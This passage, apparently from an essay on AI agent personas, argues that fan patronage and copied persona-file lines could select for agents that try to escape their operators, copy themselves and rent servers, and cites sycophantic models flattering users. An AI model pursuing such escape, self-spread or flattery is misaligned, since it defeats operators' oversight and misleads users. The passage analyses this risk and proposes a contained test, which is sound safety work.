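The files have more influence over what a persona attempts. A model may be able to open an account, ask for donations or start a copy of itself, but it is unlikely to do so unless its instructions or situation prompt it. A single line in the files can be enough, and people can copy that line exactly. Selection could therefore make agents more inclined to survive and spread, as eggsyntax expects. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained illustrate the difference between ability and inclination, since most kept their scores on standard tests but still told users what they wanted to hear.

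Patronage could therefore spread an ambition long before any persona can act on it. Suppose fans give more to personas that talk about escaping their operators, because they enjoy the drama. Operators will write such talk into more files. An agent running on a weak model will probably get stuck at the sign-up page if it tries to rent a server. When the operator switches to a stronger model, the same file may lead the agent to rent one successfully. This could happen even if charm and competence were uncorrelated, because the aim would come from patrons and the ability from the company that made the model.

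There are two reasons to doubt that this would happen often. Fans see a persona's posts but not its server logs, so they may reward talk about escape without rewarding attempts at it. The model's training also affects whether the persona acts on its words, and a commercial model may keep asking for permission regardless of the goals in its persona file. One could test this by running the most popular persona files of the past few years on a current model, in a closed environment with a funded wallet, and counting how many personas try to achieve their stated goals.
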